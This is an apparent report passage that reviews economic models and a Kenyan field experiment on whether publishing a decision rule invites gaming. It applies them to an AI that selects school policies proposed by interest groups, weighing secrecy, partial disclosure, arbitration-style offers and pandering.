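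In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods fail, one feature predicts the right decision very well but is also the easiest to fake, and some people can fake ten times as easily as others. An ordinary regression gives that feature a weight of about 3. Its average squared error is 0.27 if nobody games the rule and 3,961 once people do. The strategy-robust rule gives the feature a weight of 0.5, and its error is 9.2 if nobody games it and 1.9 once people do. A decision-maker who could keep the rule perfectly secret would therefore do better with the ordinary regression, and the robust rule is better only if people are going to find out.

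Companies often try to avoid the choice by keeping a rule secret and refitting it whenever people seem to have learned it. In the simulation, people learn each new rule, and the error is 626 after the first refit, 8.4 after the second and 4.4 after the third. After a thousand refits, the error is still slightly above the robust rule's. If the company refits using only the latest data, the weight on the easily changed feature keeps swinging between high and low.

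The robust rule requires an estimate of how difficult gaming is. When the simulated designer overestimates the difficulty by a factor of two and ignores how features interact, the error rises from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below 3,961. A bank can estimate the difficulty by experimenting on thousands of customers, but a selector's operators would have only a handful of proposers, all with strong reasons to hide how easily they can game the rule.

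A designer also has to resist raising a weight after seeing the data. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) proves that, in a model with a single weight, the best weight to commit to is lower than the one that looks best once the data are in. People hardly bother to fake a feature that counts for little, so the data on it are fairly reliable, and the decision-maker is then tempted to give it more weight. If people expect that, they will fake the feature after all. This seems to favor publishing the weights, since residents who know them can catch a selector's operators changing them after the proposals arrive.

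Björkegren and colleagues point out that if everyone is equally good at gaming, all scores rise by the same amount and the rule predicts as well as before. This reassuring result does not carry over to policies, because gaming in their model changes only what the decision-maker sees, while gaming by a policy's author can change the policy itself. For example, making exams easier makes a school policy worse. If every author does this, the selector may still pick the best policy available, but all the options will be worse.

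### What happens when people guess at a hidden rule

A low weight on pass rates discourages gaming only if authors know that the weight is low. Suppose the selector uses weights of 0.1 and 0.9 but keeps them secret, and B's author guesses 0.5 and 0.5. The author then makes exams easy enough to raise pass rates by 5 points, where an informed author would have raised them by 1. B's score rises by 0.95, slightly more than the 0.91 it would have gained if the weights were published. Secrecy has wasted the author's effort without reducing the gaming, and children would get the easier exams if B won. If the weights were reversed, the same guess would have helped residents, because the author would have underestimated the weight on pass rates, which are easy to fake.

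However, people rarely have to guess blindly. Hardt and colleagues, who set out strategic classification in 2016, warned that secrecy is "not a robust solution to the problem", because a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its results. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the main credit bureau. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites both the warning and the German project, and examines what happens when people learn a hidden rule this way but get it slightly wrong.

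Their decision-maker uses a strategy-robust rule and keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from examples, such as friends who did or did not get a loan, and respond to their estimate. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

(error rate when people respond to their estimate) − (error rate when they respond to the actual rule).

If the price is positive, the decision-maker would do better to publish.

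In the example of the bank with a pass mark of 70, a small error about the mark can have a large effect. Suppose applicants conclude from their friends' results that the mark is 68. Those who can reach 68 raise their scores to exactly 68, and those who already have 68 or 69 do nothing. Every reliable borrower with an honest score between 50 and 70 then fails. If applicants had guessed 72, only those between 50 and 52 would have lost out, by wrongly giving up. People who aimed a few points above their guess would avoid most of the damage, so the size of the effect depends on how much people trust their estimates.

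Ghalme and colleagues also prove a general condition. Let E be the share of people whose result changes because of secrecy. For some of them, a share W, secrecy turns a right result into a wrong one, and for the others, a share R, it turns a wrong result into a right one. The price of opacity is W − R, and since E = W + R,

price of opacity = E − 2R.

Everyone in R would have received a wrong decision under the open rule, so R cannot be larger than *e*, that rule's error rate. Secrecy therefore raises the error rate whenever E is more than 2*e*. The more accurate the open rule is, the less secrecy can improve on it, and the fewer misunderstandings it takes for secrecy to do worse.

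They then ran simulations on about 20,000 real applications to Prosper, an American lending platform, computing how applicants would react rather than observing it. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied a loan they would have got if they had known the rule. Applicants with few connections on the platform's social network had less to learn from and fared worse.

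These losses occur because the bank raises its pass mark, expecting people to know the rule, and then doesn't tell them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank that knew how people would guess could learn a rule to suit those guesses, and they also find cases in which the price of opacity is negative. Their work therefore does not prove that openness is always better, but it does suggest that a selector's operators should not combine a strategy-robust rule with secrecy. Such a rule is designed on the assumption that every proposal has been tailored to it, and only proposers who have worked out the rule will know how to do that.

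### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also truthfully reveal only part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), people start with beliefs about which rule is in force. The decision-maker announces a list of possible rules that includes the real one, and people drop every rule not on the list.

One of their examples shows how this can work better than either openness or silence. With their numbers multiplied by 100, passing adds 100 to an applicant's payoff and each point of faking subtracts 1. A weak applicant has an honest score of 0 and a strong one has 40, and the decision-maker wants to accept anyone whose honest score is at least 30. The actual pass mark is 50, but applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance of 50 and a 70% chance of 70.

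| What the applicants hear | Weak applicant | Strong applicant |
|---|---|---|
| "The mark is 50" | Fakes a score of 50 and passes | Fakes a score of 50 and passes |
| Nothing | Fakes a score of 70 and passes | Fakes a score of 70 and passes |
| "The mark is not 70" | Fakes a score of 10 and fails | Fakes a score of 50 and passes |

After hearing that the mark is not 70, applicants think it is 10 with probability two thirds and 50 with probability one third. The weak applicant can spend 10 points for a two-thirds chance of passing, which is worth 67 − 10 = 57, or 50 points to be certain of passing, which is worth 100 − 50 = 50. The weak applicant therefore chooses a score of 10. The strong applicant has already cleared 10, spends another 10 points to be certain, and is the only one who passes.

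The partial announcement works here because it is true but misleads the weak applicant into thinking that 10 is the most likely pass mark. The decision-maker has to know the applicants' beliefs to choose what to say. Both advantages shrink once people see who passed. A selector that relied on this trick would also be hard to reconcile with public justification, since its operators would be choosing their words to create a false impression.

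A more honest kind of vagueness can also reduce gaming. Suppose applicants think that every pass mark within a range of at least 100 points is equally likely. Each extra point of faking then adds at most one percentage point to the chance of passing, which is worth no more than the effort it takes, so nobody fakes. But a qualified applicant who falls just short of the real mark also doesn't make the effort to reach it, and fails.

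Cohen and colleagues give another example in which accuracy rises from 55% under full disclosure to 100% under the best announcement. That announcement tells people nothing they did not already believe, so the example supports silence rather than partial release. They also prove that, for pass marks on a single scale, full disclosure always turns away the fewest qualified people, and saying nothing never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure does.

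A lender can use this result to decide which mistake it fears more. The result helps a policy selector less, because a selector that adopts one policy makes both mistakes at once when it accepts a bad proposal and turns down a better one. The result is most useful if the selector may reject every proposal and keep the existing policy. Residents who would rather keep a tolerable school system than risk a bad reform would then have some reason to prefer that the selector not publish its criteria.

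### Selections that repeat

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker who uses a rule to judge applicants one after another and corrects it after mistakes. When the current rule is hidden, applicants respond to an average of the earlier rules. This closely resembles a selector whose operators withhold its criteria before each decision and explain them fully afterward.

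Applicants give the latest past rule a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. They consider only the last rule if γ is close to 0, and treat the whole history almost equally if it is close to 1. Over a long history, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many past rules matter to applicants. That is 2 rules when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

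The other important quantity is k_in, the largest number of different starting points from which applicants can end up looking the same. If authors could present eight kinds of school policy as the same attractive proposal, k_in would be at least 8.

When applicants know the current rule, the best possible guarantee on the total number of mistakes is proportional to k_out × d. Here k_out is the largest number of appearances that one applicant can choose from, and d measures how hard the rule would be to learn if nobody gamed it. When the rule is hidden, Shao and colleagues can guarantee only about

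1/(1 − γ) × k_in × k_out × d,

leaving out a logarithmic factor.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because applicants remember past rules and keep responding to them after the decision-maker corrects the rule, so the correction takes time to work. In one of the paper's constructions, a decision-maker with a public rule makes a single mistake and fixes it, while one with a hidden rule makes about 1/(1 − γ) mistakes. Suppose a selector's operators use pass rates for many years, then replace them with a reading test without announcing it. If γ is 0.9, the new criterion needs seven selections before it makes up more than half of what policy authors expect.

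The factor k_in appears because the decision-maker has less information when the rule is hidden. Under a public rule, applicants who cannot pass have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the true features of the people it rejects. Under a hidden rule, applicants have to guess, and some may change their features and still be rejected. The decision-maker then has up to k_in possible sets of original features to consider, so it learns less from each mistake.

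Shao and colleagues show that each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but not that both always apply together. To deal with applicants' long memories, they change the rule rarely, so that people have time to catch up. With γ = 0.9, the method updates only after 12 mistakes, which would be hard to accept if each mistake were a national policy. Announcing the change would let people catch up much faster.

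These are worst-case results. The model assumes that an opponent picks the applicants, that a perfect rule exists, and that the decision-maker always finds out whether it was right. An AI selecting policies would seldom find out how the policies it rejected would have turned out. That probably makes learning from mistakes slower under both openness and secrecy, so it is hard to say how the comparison between them would change.

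### Models in which secrecy works

Economists have found conditions under which secrecy helps. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models someone who pays an agent for two tasks. Both tasks matter, but only the agent knows which is easier. An agent who knows how much each task pays concentrates on the easy one, while an agent who dislikes risk and is unsure of the payments does some of both.

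Suppose, for example, that the designer of a school policy can raise maths results by 10 points, or reading results by 9, or maths by 5 and reading by 4.5. Under a public rule that weighs the subjects equally, the maths-only policy scores 5 and the balanced one 4.75, so the designer chooses maths only. If the operators instead toss a coin to decide which subject counts for 80% and which for 20%, and keep the result secret, the maths-only policy scores either 8 or 2, while the balanced one scores 4.9 or 4.6. A cautious designer then chooses the balanced policy. The secret scheme exposes the designer to more risk, but Ederer and colleagues identify settings in which it is better overall.

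This benefit depends on the agent disliking risk, but a contest can make the agent prefer it. If a rival proposal is sure to score 6, an author who focuses only on maths wins half the time, while an author who proposes the balanced policy never wins. Since a selector adopts only the top proposal, hidden weights could lead authors to propose extreme policies. A lobby that submits proposals every year can also risk losing in any one year.

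*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares exams to speed checks. Suppose that speeding is worth £20 to a driver and the fine is £100. If the police secretly cover a tenth of the roads, the expected fine is £10 and everybody speeds everywhere, so the police do better to announce where they are, which at least stops speeding there. If they cover three tenths of the roads, the expected fine is £30. Secrecy then stops speeding on every road, while an announcement would stop it on only three tenths of them. Lazear argues by the same logic that teachers should tell children who find learning hard exactly what is in the exam, and should be vaguer with children who learn easily.

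Whether secrecy helps in these models depends on what people do when they are uncertain. In Lazear's model they drive slowly everywhere or study the whole syllabus, and in Ederer and colleagues' model they work on both tasks. All of that effort is useful, so secrecy helps by spreading it out. In the loan models the effort is mostly useless, and good applicants need to know the rule in order to pass, so secrecy mainly makes it harder for them to pass. The effect of secrecy also depends on what people can learn. Applicants can gradually work out a fixed pass mark, but drivers cannot predict tomorrow's patrols from today's if the police choose them at random.

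For a selector, Lazear's argument applies best to checks on the figures in a proposal. Auditors could publish how many figures they will check and the penalty for inflating one, and keep secret only which figures they will check. If the checks are frequent enough and the penalty is large enough, authors do best not to inflate any figure. The argument gives much less support to hiding a fixed weight on pass rates, because authors can learn the weight over time and it doesn't push them towards better teaching in the meantime.

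### When gaming is possible at all

All these models assume that people can change their features and benefit from doing so. Cofone and Strandburg list conditions that must hold for disclosure to lead to socially harmful gaming. Most of these conditions are easier to meet when someone is writing a policy.

| Condition | Loan applicant or prisoner | Author of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule relies on a loose proxy | Varies | Nearly always, since the selector must forecast effects |
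| The person can change the feature | Often not, as with past arrests | Usually, by rewriting the proposal |
| The person can work out which changes to make together | Hard if the rule is complex | Easier with paid analysts and a single document |
| The change is worth its cost | Often not | Often, since others may bear most of the cost |
| Disclosure reveals more than people would have guessed | Not for obvious features | Not for the goal or cost, but probably for weights and tests |
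| The change does not make the person more deserving | Varies | Varies |

Cofone and Strandburg mostly dismiss false reporting as a danger of disclosure, because a decision maker can get its data from third parties, and few applicants can hack into a database. But a policy proposal consists largely of its author's predictions. Nobody has a record of how a school policy will affect pass rates in five years, so an author who knows that the selection depends mostly on this forecast can make it more optimistic. The selector would need to get its forecasts from someone other than the author to restore the protection that Cofone and Strandburg describe.

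They also argue that gaming a rule can do good when the rule is wrong. Suppose a parole formula predicts rearrest for any crime, but the parole board cares only about violence. A prisoner who is likely to be rearrested for drugs, but not for violence, might win parole by lying about an addiction, and the lie would correct the formula's mistake. Similarly, a reading programme for four-year-olds may be the best policy available but lose because it won't raise exam results for a decade. A proposer who knows that the selector counts pass rates can add some exam practice for older pupils so that the better policy can win. Keeping the criteria secret would prevent this correction as well as harmful gaming.

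The condition about cost probably differs most between individuals and policy authors. A borrower who opens unnecessary credit cards pays for them, but an author can make exams easier by adding a sentence to a proposal, and the children bear the consequences. In the linear model, the author's c is very small, and as c approaches zero, the change β/c grows without limit for any positive weight. Authors hold back mainly because they care about the policy itself. A teachers' union that wants demanding exams gives up something it values when it proposes easy ones, but a company that wants only to sell textbooks does not.

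## Mathematical models of proposals made to a chooser whose preferences are uncertain

Models of scoring rules start with a given proposal and describe how far its author will alter it to score better. Authors also choose which policy to propose, and what they know about the selector affects that choice even if nobody misrepresents a proposal.

The closest match economists have studied is final-offer arbitration, which settles pay disputes. An employer and a union each submit one offer, and the arbitrator must pick one of them unchanged. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can set any award. Carl Stevens proposed the final-offer version in the 1960s because he thought that barring the arbitrator from compromising would push the two sides to settle.

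### How far apart the two offers will be

Suppose the employer offers a pay rise of *a* and the union asks for *b*, which is higher. The arbitrator has an ideal rise in mind and picks whichever offer is closer to it, so the employer wins if the ideal lies below the midpoint of the offers. Neither side knows the ideal, but both have the same beliefs about it. Write F for the probability that it lies below the midpoint, and f for the density there, which measures how likely the ideal is to lie very close to that point. The average award is then

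*a*F + *b*(1 − F).

The union wants this to be as high as possible. If it asks for slightly more, it gains the extra amount whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F. But the midpoint moves up by half as much, so the union wins less often, and each lost win costs it *b* − *a*. The union stops raising its offer when the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − F = ½(*b* − *a*)f.

The employer reasons in the same way about lowering its offer, and stops when

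F = ½(*b* − *a*)f.

The right-hand sides are identical, so F must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median *m* of the arbitrator's possible ideals, and each side wins half the time. Putting F = ½ into either equation gives

*b* − *a* = 1/f(*m*).

This result comes from Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980) and Brams and Merrill's *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983). The second paper also gives the conditions under which such a pair of offers exists. The result assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss and that both care only about the average award. For a normal distribution, f(*m*) is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, so the offers are about 2.5 standard deviations apart.

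Suppose, for example, that a teachers' union and a builders' association each propose how to divide a school fund between teaching and buildings, and each wants as much as possible for its own side. Both think the selector's ideal share for teaching is around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The builders will propose about 37.5% for teaching and the union about 62.5%, a gap of 25 points. If either moved closer to 50%, it would win more often, but it would give up too much each time it won.

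### What happens when everyone knows the ideal

If the operators publish the selector's ideal of 50%, the gap between the two proposals closes. A union that asked for 60% would lose to builders who proposed 41%, since 41% is closer to 50%. The union could then beat them with 58%, and so on until both propose 50%.

Whether this is good for residents depends on whether the selector's ideal is right. Suppose children would do best if 70% of the fund went to teaching.

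| The selector's ideal | What proposers expect | The proposals | Distance of the winner from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, public | 70% | 70% and 70% | 0 |
| 70%, secret | Around 70% | 57.5% and 82.5% | 12.5 |
| 50%, public | 50% | 50% and 50% | 20 |
| 50%, secret | Around 50% | 37.5% and 62.5% | 32.5 or 7.5 |
| 50%, secret | Around 70% | 57.5% and 82.5% | 12.5 |

Publishing is clearly better when the ideal is right. When the ideal is mistaken, publishing causes every proposal to cluster around it, leaving the selector no better option. Secrecy does not usually correct the mistake either. In the fourth row, the selector is indifferent between the two proposals, and the winner is still 20 points off on average. If the harm to children grows with the square of the distance, secrecy increases the average harm, because the average squared distance rises from 400 to about 556.

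Secrecy does help in the last row, where proposers wrongly believe that the selector's ideal is what is best for children. They centre their proposals on 70%, and the selector has to take the one closest to its mistaken ideal. Dan-Cohen saw this kind of benefit in telling the public one rule and officials another. The benefit would last only until proposers noticed that the lower proposal kept winning.

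Another drawback of publishing the criteria is that a menu of proposals restrains the AI only while proposers are unsure which policy it considers ideal. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, summarise an early result by the economist Vincent Crawford. If both sides know the arbitrator's ideal, then final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, and conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may write the award, almost certainly both lead to that ideal. By the same reasoning, an AI with a published ideal gets the policy it would have written itself, at least if its proposers can think of that policy.

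An arbitrator can bring two sides' offers closer together without publishing anything. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986) describes a procedure in which the arbitrator picks one of the offers if the arbitrator's ideal settlement falls between them, but imposes the ideal if it falls outside. A union then gains nothing from an extreme demand when the arbitrator is very sympathetic, because the award in that case doesn't depend on the demand. If the distribution of possible ideals is symmetric with a single peak, both sides offer its median, even though neither knows the ideal. But the procedure would require the AI to impose policies of its own, which a selector by definition cannot do.

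### How police unions and towns behaved

Ashenfelter and Bloom tested these ideas on pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police. Under a 1977 law, a dispute went to conventional arbitration if both sides agreed, and otherwise to final-offer arbitration. The same panel of arbitrators handled both kinds of case, so the awards they wrote in conventional cases are a guide to what they wanted in final-offer cases, where they could only choose one side's offer.

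The table compares the average offers with two predictions from the formula. The first uses all the variation in what arbitrators seemed to want. The second uses only the variation left after Ashenfelter and Bloom accounted for growth in local incomes, previous police pay, and the town's taxes and debt.

| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns' average offer | 5.0% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Unions' average offer | 7.1% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
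| Actual gap, in points | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Predicted gap, all variation | 6.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Predicted gap, remaining variation | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Cases the towns won | 32% | 35% | 27% |

The offers clearly did not converge, which supports the basic prediction about uncertainty. The first set of predictions is much too large, probably because a town and its police union know their own case well and are less uncertain than an outsider looking at the whole state. The second set is much closer. But the estimated effects of taxes, debt and previous pay changed from year to year, so some of the agreement may be luck, and the arbitrators' choices in 1978 did not fit the simple model well.

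The formula also predicts that each side wins half the time, but the unions won about two thirds to three quarters of the cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom found no evidence of bias in 1979 or 1980, since arbitrators seemed to apply the same standards as when they wrote their own awards. They concluded that the unions disliked risk more than the towns did and therefore asked for less. This fits Farber's finding that the more risk-averse side makes the more reasonable offer and wins more often. When the unions won, their rises were smaller on average than those from conventional arbitration in 1979 and 1980.

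Secret criteria may favor proposers for whom losing a proposal matters less. A large company that submits ten policies can make each of them bold. A parents' group with one chance to save its school will probably ask for less than it wants. If its proposal is then selected, the policy will be more modest than the group wanted, even if the selector treats both proposers alike.

### Whether uncertainty leads to earlier agreement

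Uncertainty also gives the two sides a reason to settle before the selector chooses. If the teachers' union dislikes risk, it might accept a certain 47% over a coin toss between 37.5% and 62.5%. Equally cautious builders might concede 53%. Both sides then prefer any share between 47% and 53% to going to the selector. Farber showed that this range widens as the sides become less certain of the arbitrator's preferences, but that their final offers also move further apart. The result is therefore more extreme if they fail to settle.

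The New Jersey record does not show that uncertainty produces settlements. The share of negotiations that ended in arbitration fell from 49% in 1978 to 34% in 1979 and 30% in 1980, as the two sides presumably learned what arbitrators wanted. Ashenfelter and Bloom thought the fall was consistent with such learning, and it resembles Crawford's prediction that people who know the outcome will agree to it and save the cost of arbitration. But three years of data under a new law, with no comparison group, are weak evidence, and much of the fall came after a confused first year.

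Two sides that expect the same decision from an arbitrator may still fail to settle. Bazerman and Farber compared the room for settlement under the two kinds of arbitration and concluded that differing expectations alone cannot explain why unions and employers fail to agree. If so, publishing a selector's criteria would give proposers the same expectations but would not end their disputes.

It is also unclear whether residents should want proposers to settle. If the union and the builders submit a joint plan for 50%, residents avoid the extremes, but the selector has no other proposal to compare it with. Parents who wanted 70% for teaching also had no part in the bargain.

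### Recommending what looks good

In a pay dispute, the two sides want opposite things and the arbitrator can see exactly what each offer means. Many policy proposers, by contrast, want roughly what residents want and know more than the selector about which policy would work. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that such a proposer may still recommend the worse of two policies.

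In their model, an adviser knows the value of each project and the chooser doesn't. Both want the better project to be chosen. They disagree only about doing nothing, which has some value to the chooser and none to the adviser. One of their examples can be adapted to school policy. A ministry that knows the true values can recommend tutoring software, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 to residents, or a reading scheme, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Suppose the selector can also keep the existing system, which is worth 5.2.

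If the ministry always recommended the better policy, recommending the software would prove it was worth 7. Recommending the reading scheme would show only that the software was worth 1, so the scheme would be worth 5 on average. The selector would always adopt the software when the ministry recommended it and always reject the reading scheme, since 5 is less than 5.2.

In equilibrium, the ministry therefore recommends the software a third of the time when the software is worth 1 and the reading scheme is worth 4. Because it holds back some of the weaker reading schemes, those it recommends are worth 5.2 on average, and the selector adopts them a quarter of the time. Che and colleagues call the ministry's behaviour pandering. The software is worth less on average, at 4 against the scheme's 5, but the ministry panders towards it because it looks better once recommended.

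Residents get 5.75 on average. They would get 6 if the selector let the ministry choose, even though the ministry would never keep the existing system. They would get about 6.08 if the selector announced in advance that it would adopt the software whenever the ministry recommended it, and adopt the reading scheme one time in four when the ministry recommended that. The ministry already faced these odds, but the selector would now have promised to keep to them whatever it inferred, so the ministry could recommend the better policy every time without hurting the reading scheme's chances.

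How much proposers pander to the AI depends on what its operators publish. If the operators reveal which kinds of policy the AI finds promising, proposers learn what to pander to. If they publish a rule for accepting proposals and cannot depart from it later, proposers pander less. Che and colleagues prove that when values vary continuously, even the best rule leaves some pandering. That rule also requires the AI to reject some good policies by lottery, which is awkward to justify to residents, who may reasonably ask why.

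Keeping the selector's standards secret would not remove the problem. Che and colleagues extend their model to a chooser who privately knows the value of doing nothing, and report that their main conclusions still hold. A ministry that is unsure what standard a proposal must meet still has a reason to recommend whichever one is most likely to meet it.

Changing what the selector knows may help more. If information shows only how two policies compare with each other, and not how either compares with the existing system, the selector is better off without that information unless it can commit to ignoring it. A test that favors software for its good reputation might provide this kind of information. If so, deleting the test would help residents more than hiding it.

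A better fallback can also leave residents worse off. They get 6 when the existing school system is worth 5, because the ministry is honest, but only 5.5 when it is worth 5.5, because the ministry then panders too much. Che and colleagues suggest that rival advisers could have a similar effect, since each adviser would also have to beat its rivals, but they left this for later work. If they are right, a longer menu would give residents more to choose from but make each adviser less willing to submit a good policy that looks unpromising.

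### Rejecting good proposals to get better ones

Other proposers want different things than residents do and have several policies they could submit. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study someone who sets the range of acceptable projects and lets an agent choose among them. That person can check the features of the chosen project, but only the agent knows which other projects were available.

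The 2008 version of Armstrong and Vickers's paper explains that the question arose from merger policy. Suppose a regulator wants the largest total benefit to firms and consumers, and a firm has two possible mergers. If the regulator allows any merger with a positive total benefit, the firm proposes the more profitable one, even if the other would do more good overall. A rule that blocks every merger harmful to consumers can force the firm to propose the better one, even though the regulator also cares about firms.

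Suppose a textbook company can always submit policy X, which earns it 9 and is worth 2 to residents. With probability *p*, it can also submit policy Y, which earns it 5 and is worth 6 to residents. If the selector accepts anything that benefits residents, the company submits X and residents get 2. If the selector demands a benefit of at least 4, residents get 6 when Y is available and nothing when it isn't, which is 6*p* on average. The stricter rule is better for residents on average whenever *p* is more than a third.

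Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule forbids some that would do good. The rule should set each project's minimum value equal to the average value of the agent's next-favourite acceptable project. This makes the minimum higher for projects that benefit the agent more. An agent who gains nothing from a project has no reason to prefer it to a better one, so the minimum for that project is zero.

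Their equation has a neat solution in one simple case. Let a policy's profit *u* to the company lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its value to residents anywhere between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely and unrelated. Let the number of policies available to the company vary randomly (as a Poisson distribution) around an average of μ. If only residents' interests count, the best bar is

*r*(*u*) = μ*u*/(4 + μ*u*).

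A company that has one available policy on average should have to offer residents at least 0.2 to win approval for its most profitable policy. If it has twelve, the minimum rises to 0.75. This suggests treating a large lobby that can choose among a dozen drafts more strictly than a teacher with one idea.

However, proposers may have to work to find policies. In a second version of the model, which includes this effort, Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule may allow some slightly harmful projects, because an agent who expects a strict rule will not search very hard. Teachers who write proposals in the evenings might need the encouragement of a looser rule more than a company with a policy department.

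The stricter rule works only if proposers know about it. If the operators keep the bar secret, the company submits X, the selector rejects it, and residents get neither policy. This is a good argument for publishing the bar in advance. It is also an argument for keeping to it, because once the company has submitted X, the selector has a reason to accept it, since a benefit of 2 is better than nothing. If companies expect the selector to give in, they will all submit their version of X.

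But publishing the bar is safe here only because the company has a fixed set of policies. A company that can redraft X will add just enough for residents to reach 4 and keep the remaining gains for itself. The operators would also need to know how much each proposer gains from its policy, which a company has an incentive to understate.

These two models reach different conclusions about openness mainly because they make different assumptions about what the chooser can check. Armstrong and Vickers assume that the chooser can see what a proposal is worth, so a public standard makes the proposer submit something better. Che and colleagues assume that the chooser can't, so a proposer who knows what looks good has a reason to submit that instead. They point out that their problem would become trivial if the chooser could see a project's value once the proposer had recommended it. In school policy,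 a chooser can probably check the cost of a new building but not its effect on learning.

### More issues, more proposers and more rounds

The arbitration result concerns a single number, such as a pay rise. *Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986) gives conditions for an equilibrium when a dispute covers several issues, but a school policy also has features that the selector doesn't score. Publishing the criteria would make rival proposals converge only on the features it does score. If the selector scores teaching and cost but not who supplies the textbooks, both sides will propose its ideal teaching and cost, and each will give the textbook contract to its friends.

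It also matters that there are only two sides and that they want opposite things. If four proposers all want more money for buildings, an extreme proposal can't lose to a rival that favors teaching. The four would still compete with one another to be selected, so publishing an ideal of 50% for buildings might bring their proposals down to it. If the ideal were secret, they could agree to ask for at least 30 percentage points more for buildings than they expect the selector to want.

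Proposers who return every year should become less uncertain about the chooser's preferences, and their offers should then converge even if the criteria stay secret. If the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 4, the predicted gap between offers falls from 25 points to 10. New Jersey's offers did not converge between 1978 and 1980, but its towns and unions faced an arbitrator drawn from a panel whose members differed. Proposers could more easily learn the criteria of a single AI that applied the same ones each year, so secrecy would probably keep their proposals apart for less time.

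*Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* (1991) finds that outcomes are only "crudely responsive" to the merits when each side privately knows something about the true value of the case. This is so even though an arbitrator can take a pay offer, such as a 6% raise, at face value. An AI that relied on proposers' own forecasts of their policies' effects would probably do worse, because those forecasts could be wrong.

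## A field experiment on the cost of publishing a decision rule

The models show how publishing a rule can make it less accurate, but they don't measure the loss when real people respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured it in Kenya in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They used the linear model to design strategy-robust rules and compared these with standard ones, telling only some participants the formula.

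The experiment was modelled on Kenya's phone-based lenders, which decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Some borrowers game these systems. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people instead. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Each week, participants received a small fixed sum for uploading their data, plus up to about $10 that depended on how they had used their phones. The average payment was close to $4.80, the size of a typical phone-based loan.

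### Measuring how easily people can fake each habit

In some weeks, the researchers offered no reward for any behaviour and recorded what people normally did. In others, they picked one behaviour and one price at random for each person. One participant might earn 12 cents for each incoming call, while another might lose a few cents. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the prices.

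People sometimes responded indirectly. For example, those who were paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. Most such side effects were too small to measure reliably, so the researchers left them out of the final model.

The table shows how much an average person would change each behaviour in a week if paid one cent per action, according to the estimated costs. It also shows the two rules the researchers built to pay people according to their income, with weights in cents per action.

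| Behaviour | Change for one cent per action | Weight in standard rule | Weight in robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 27 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 18 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Calls made | 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Fixed amount | – | 301 | 305 |

People with higher incomes tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so the standard rule rewarded calls and penalized texts. But texting habits are easy to change. Someone who knew the standard rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make about one more call. The robust rule put 73% less weight on texts sent and only 13% less on calls. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to fake.

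These weights and costs imply that the average person could raise the week's payment by only about 5 cents under the standard rule and 1 cent under the robust one. Gaming reduces accuracy mostly because some people game much more than others. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it predicted the accuracy of disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody games.

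### How the researchers varied what people knew

In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a trait for the app to detect, such as high income, intelligence or being married. They also randomized whether a standard or a robust rule determined the payment, and whether the participant saw the formula.

Participants in the secret group learned only that they could earn up to $10 if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as being "a high income earner". The others also saw the formula in plain language. One version offered 200 shillings (about $2), minus 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent and another shilling for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 shillings for every 10 calls made. These participants could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them.

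The researchers limited each rule to three features so that it would fit on a small phone screen, and rounded the weights because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals. Once participants had seen the formula for a trait, they never received the secret version for that trait.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared what a rule paid each participant with what it should have paid given the person's actual trait, which they mostly knew from a survey. The rule for detecting marriage should have paid $10 to a married person and nothing to an unmarried one. For income, the correct payment rose with earnings and reached $10 at the 90th percentile. The researchers squared the gaps between actual and correct payments, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

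### What disclosure cost

The table shows the average error across all the traits, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
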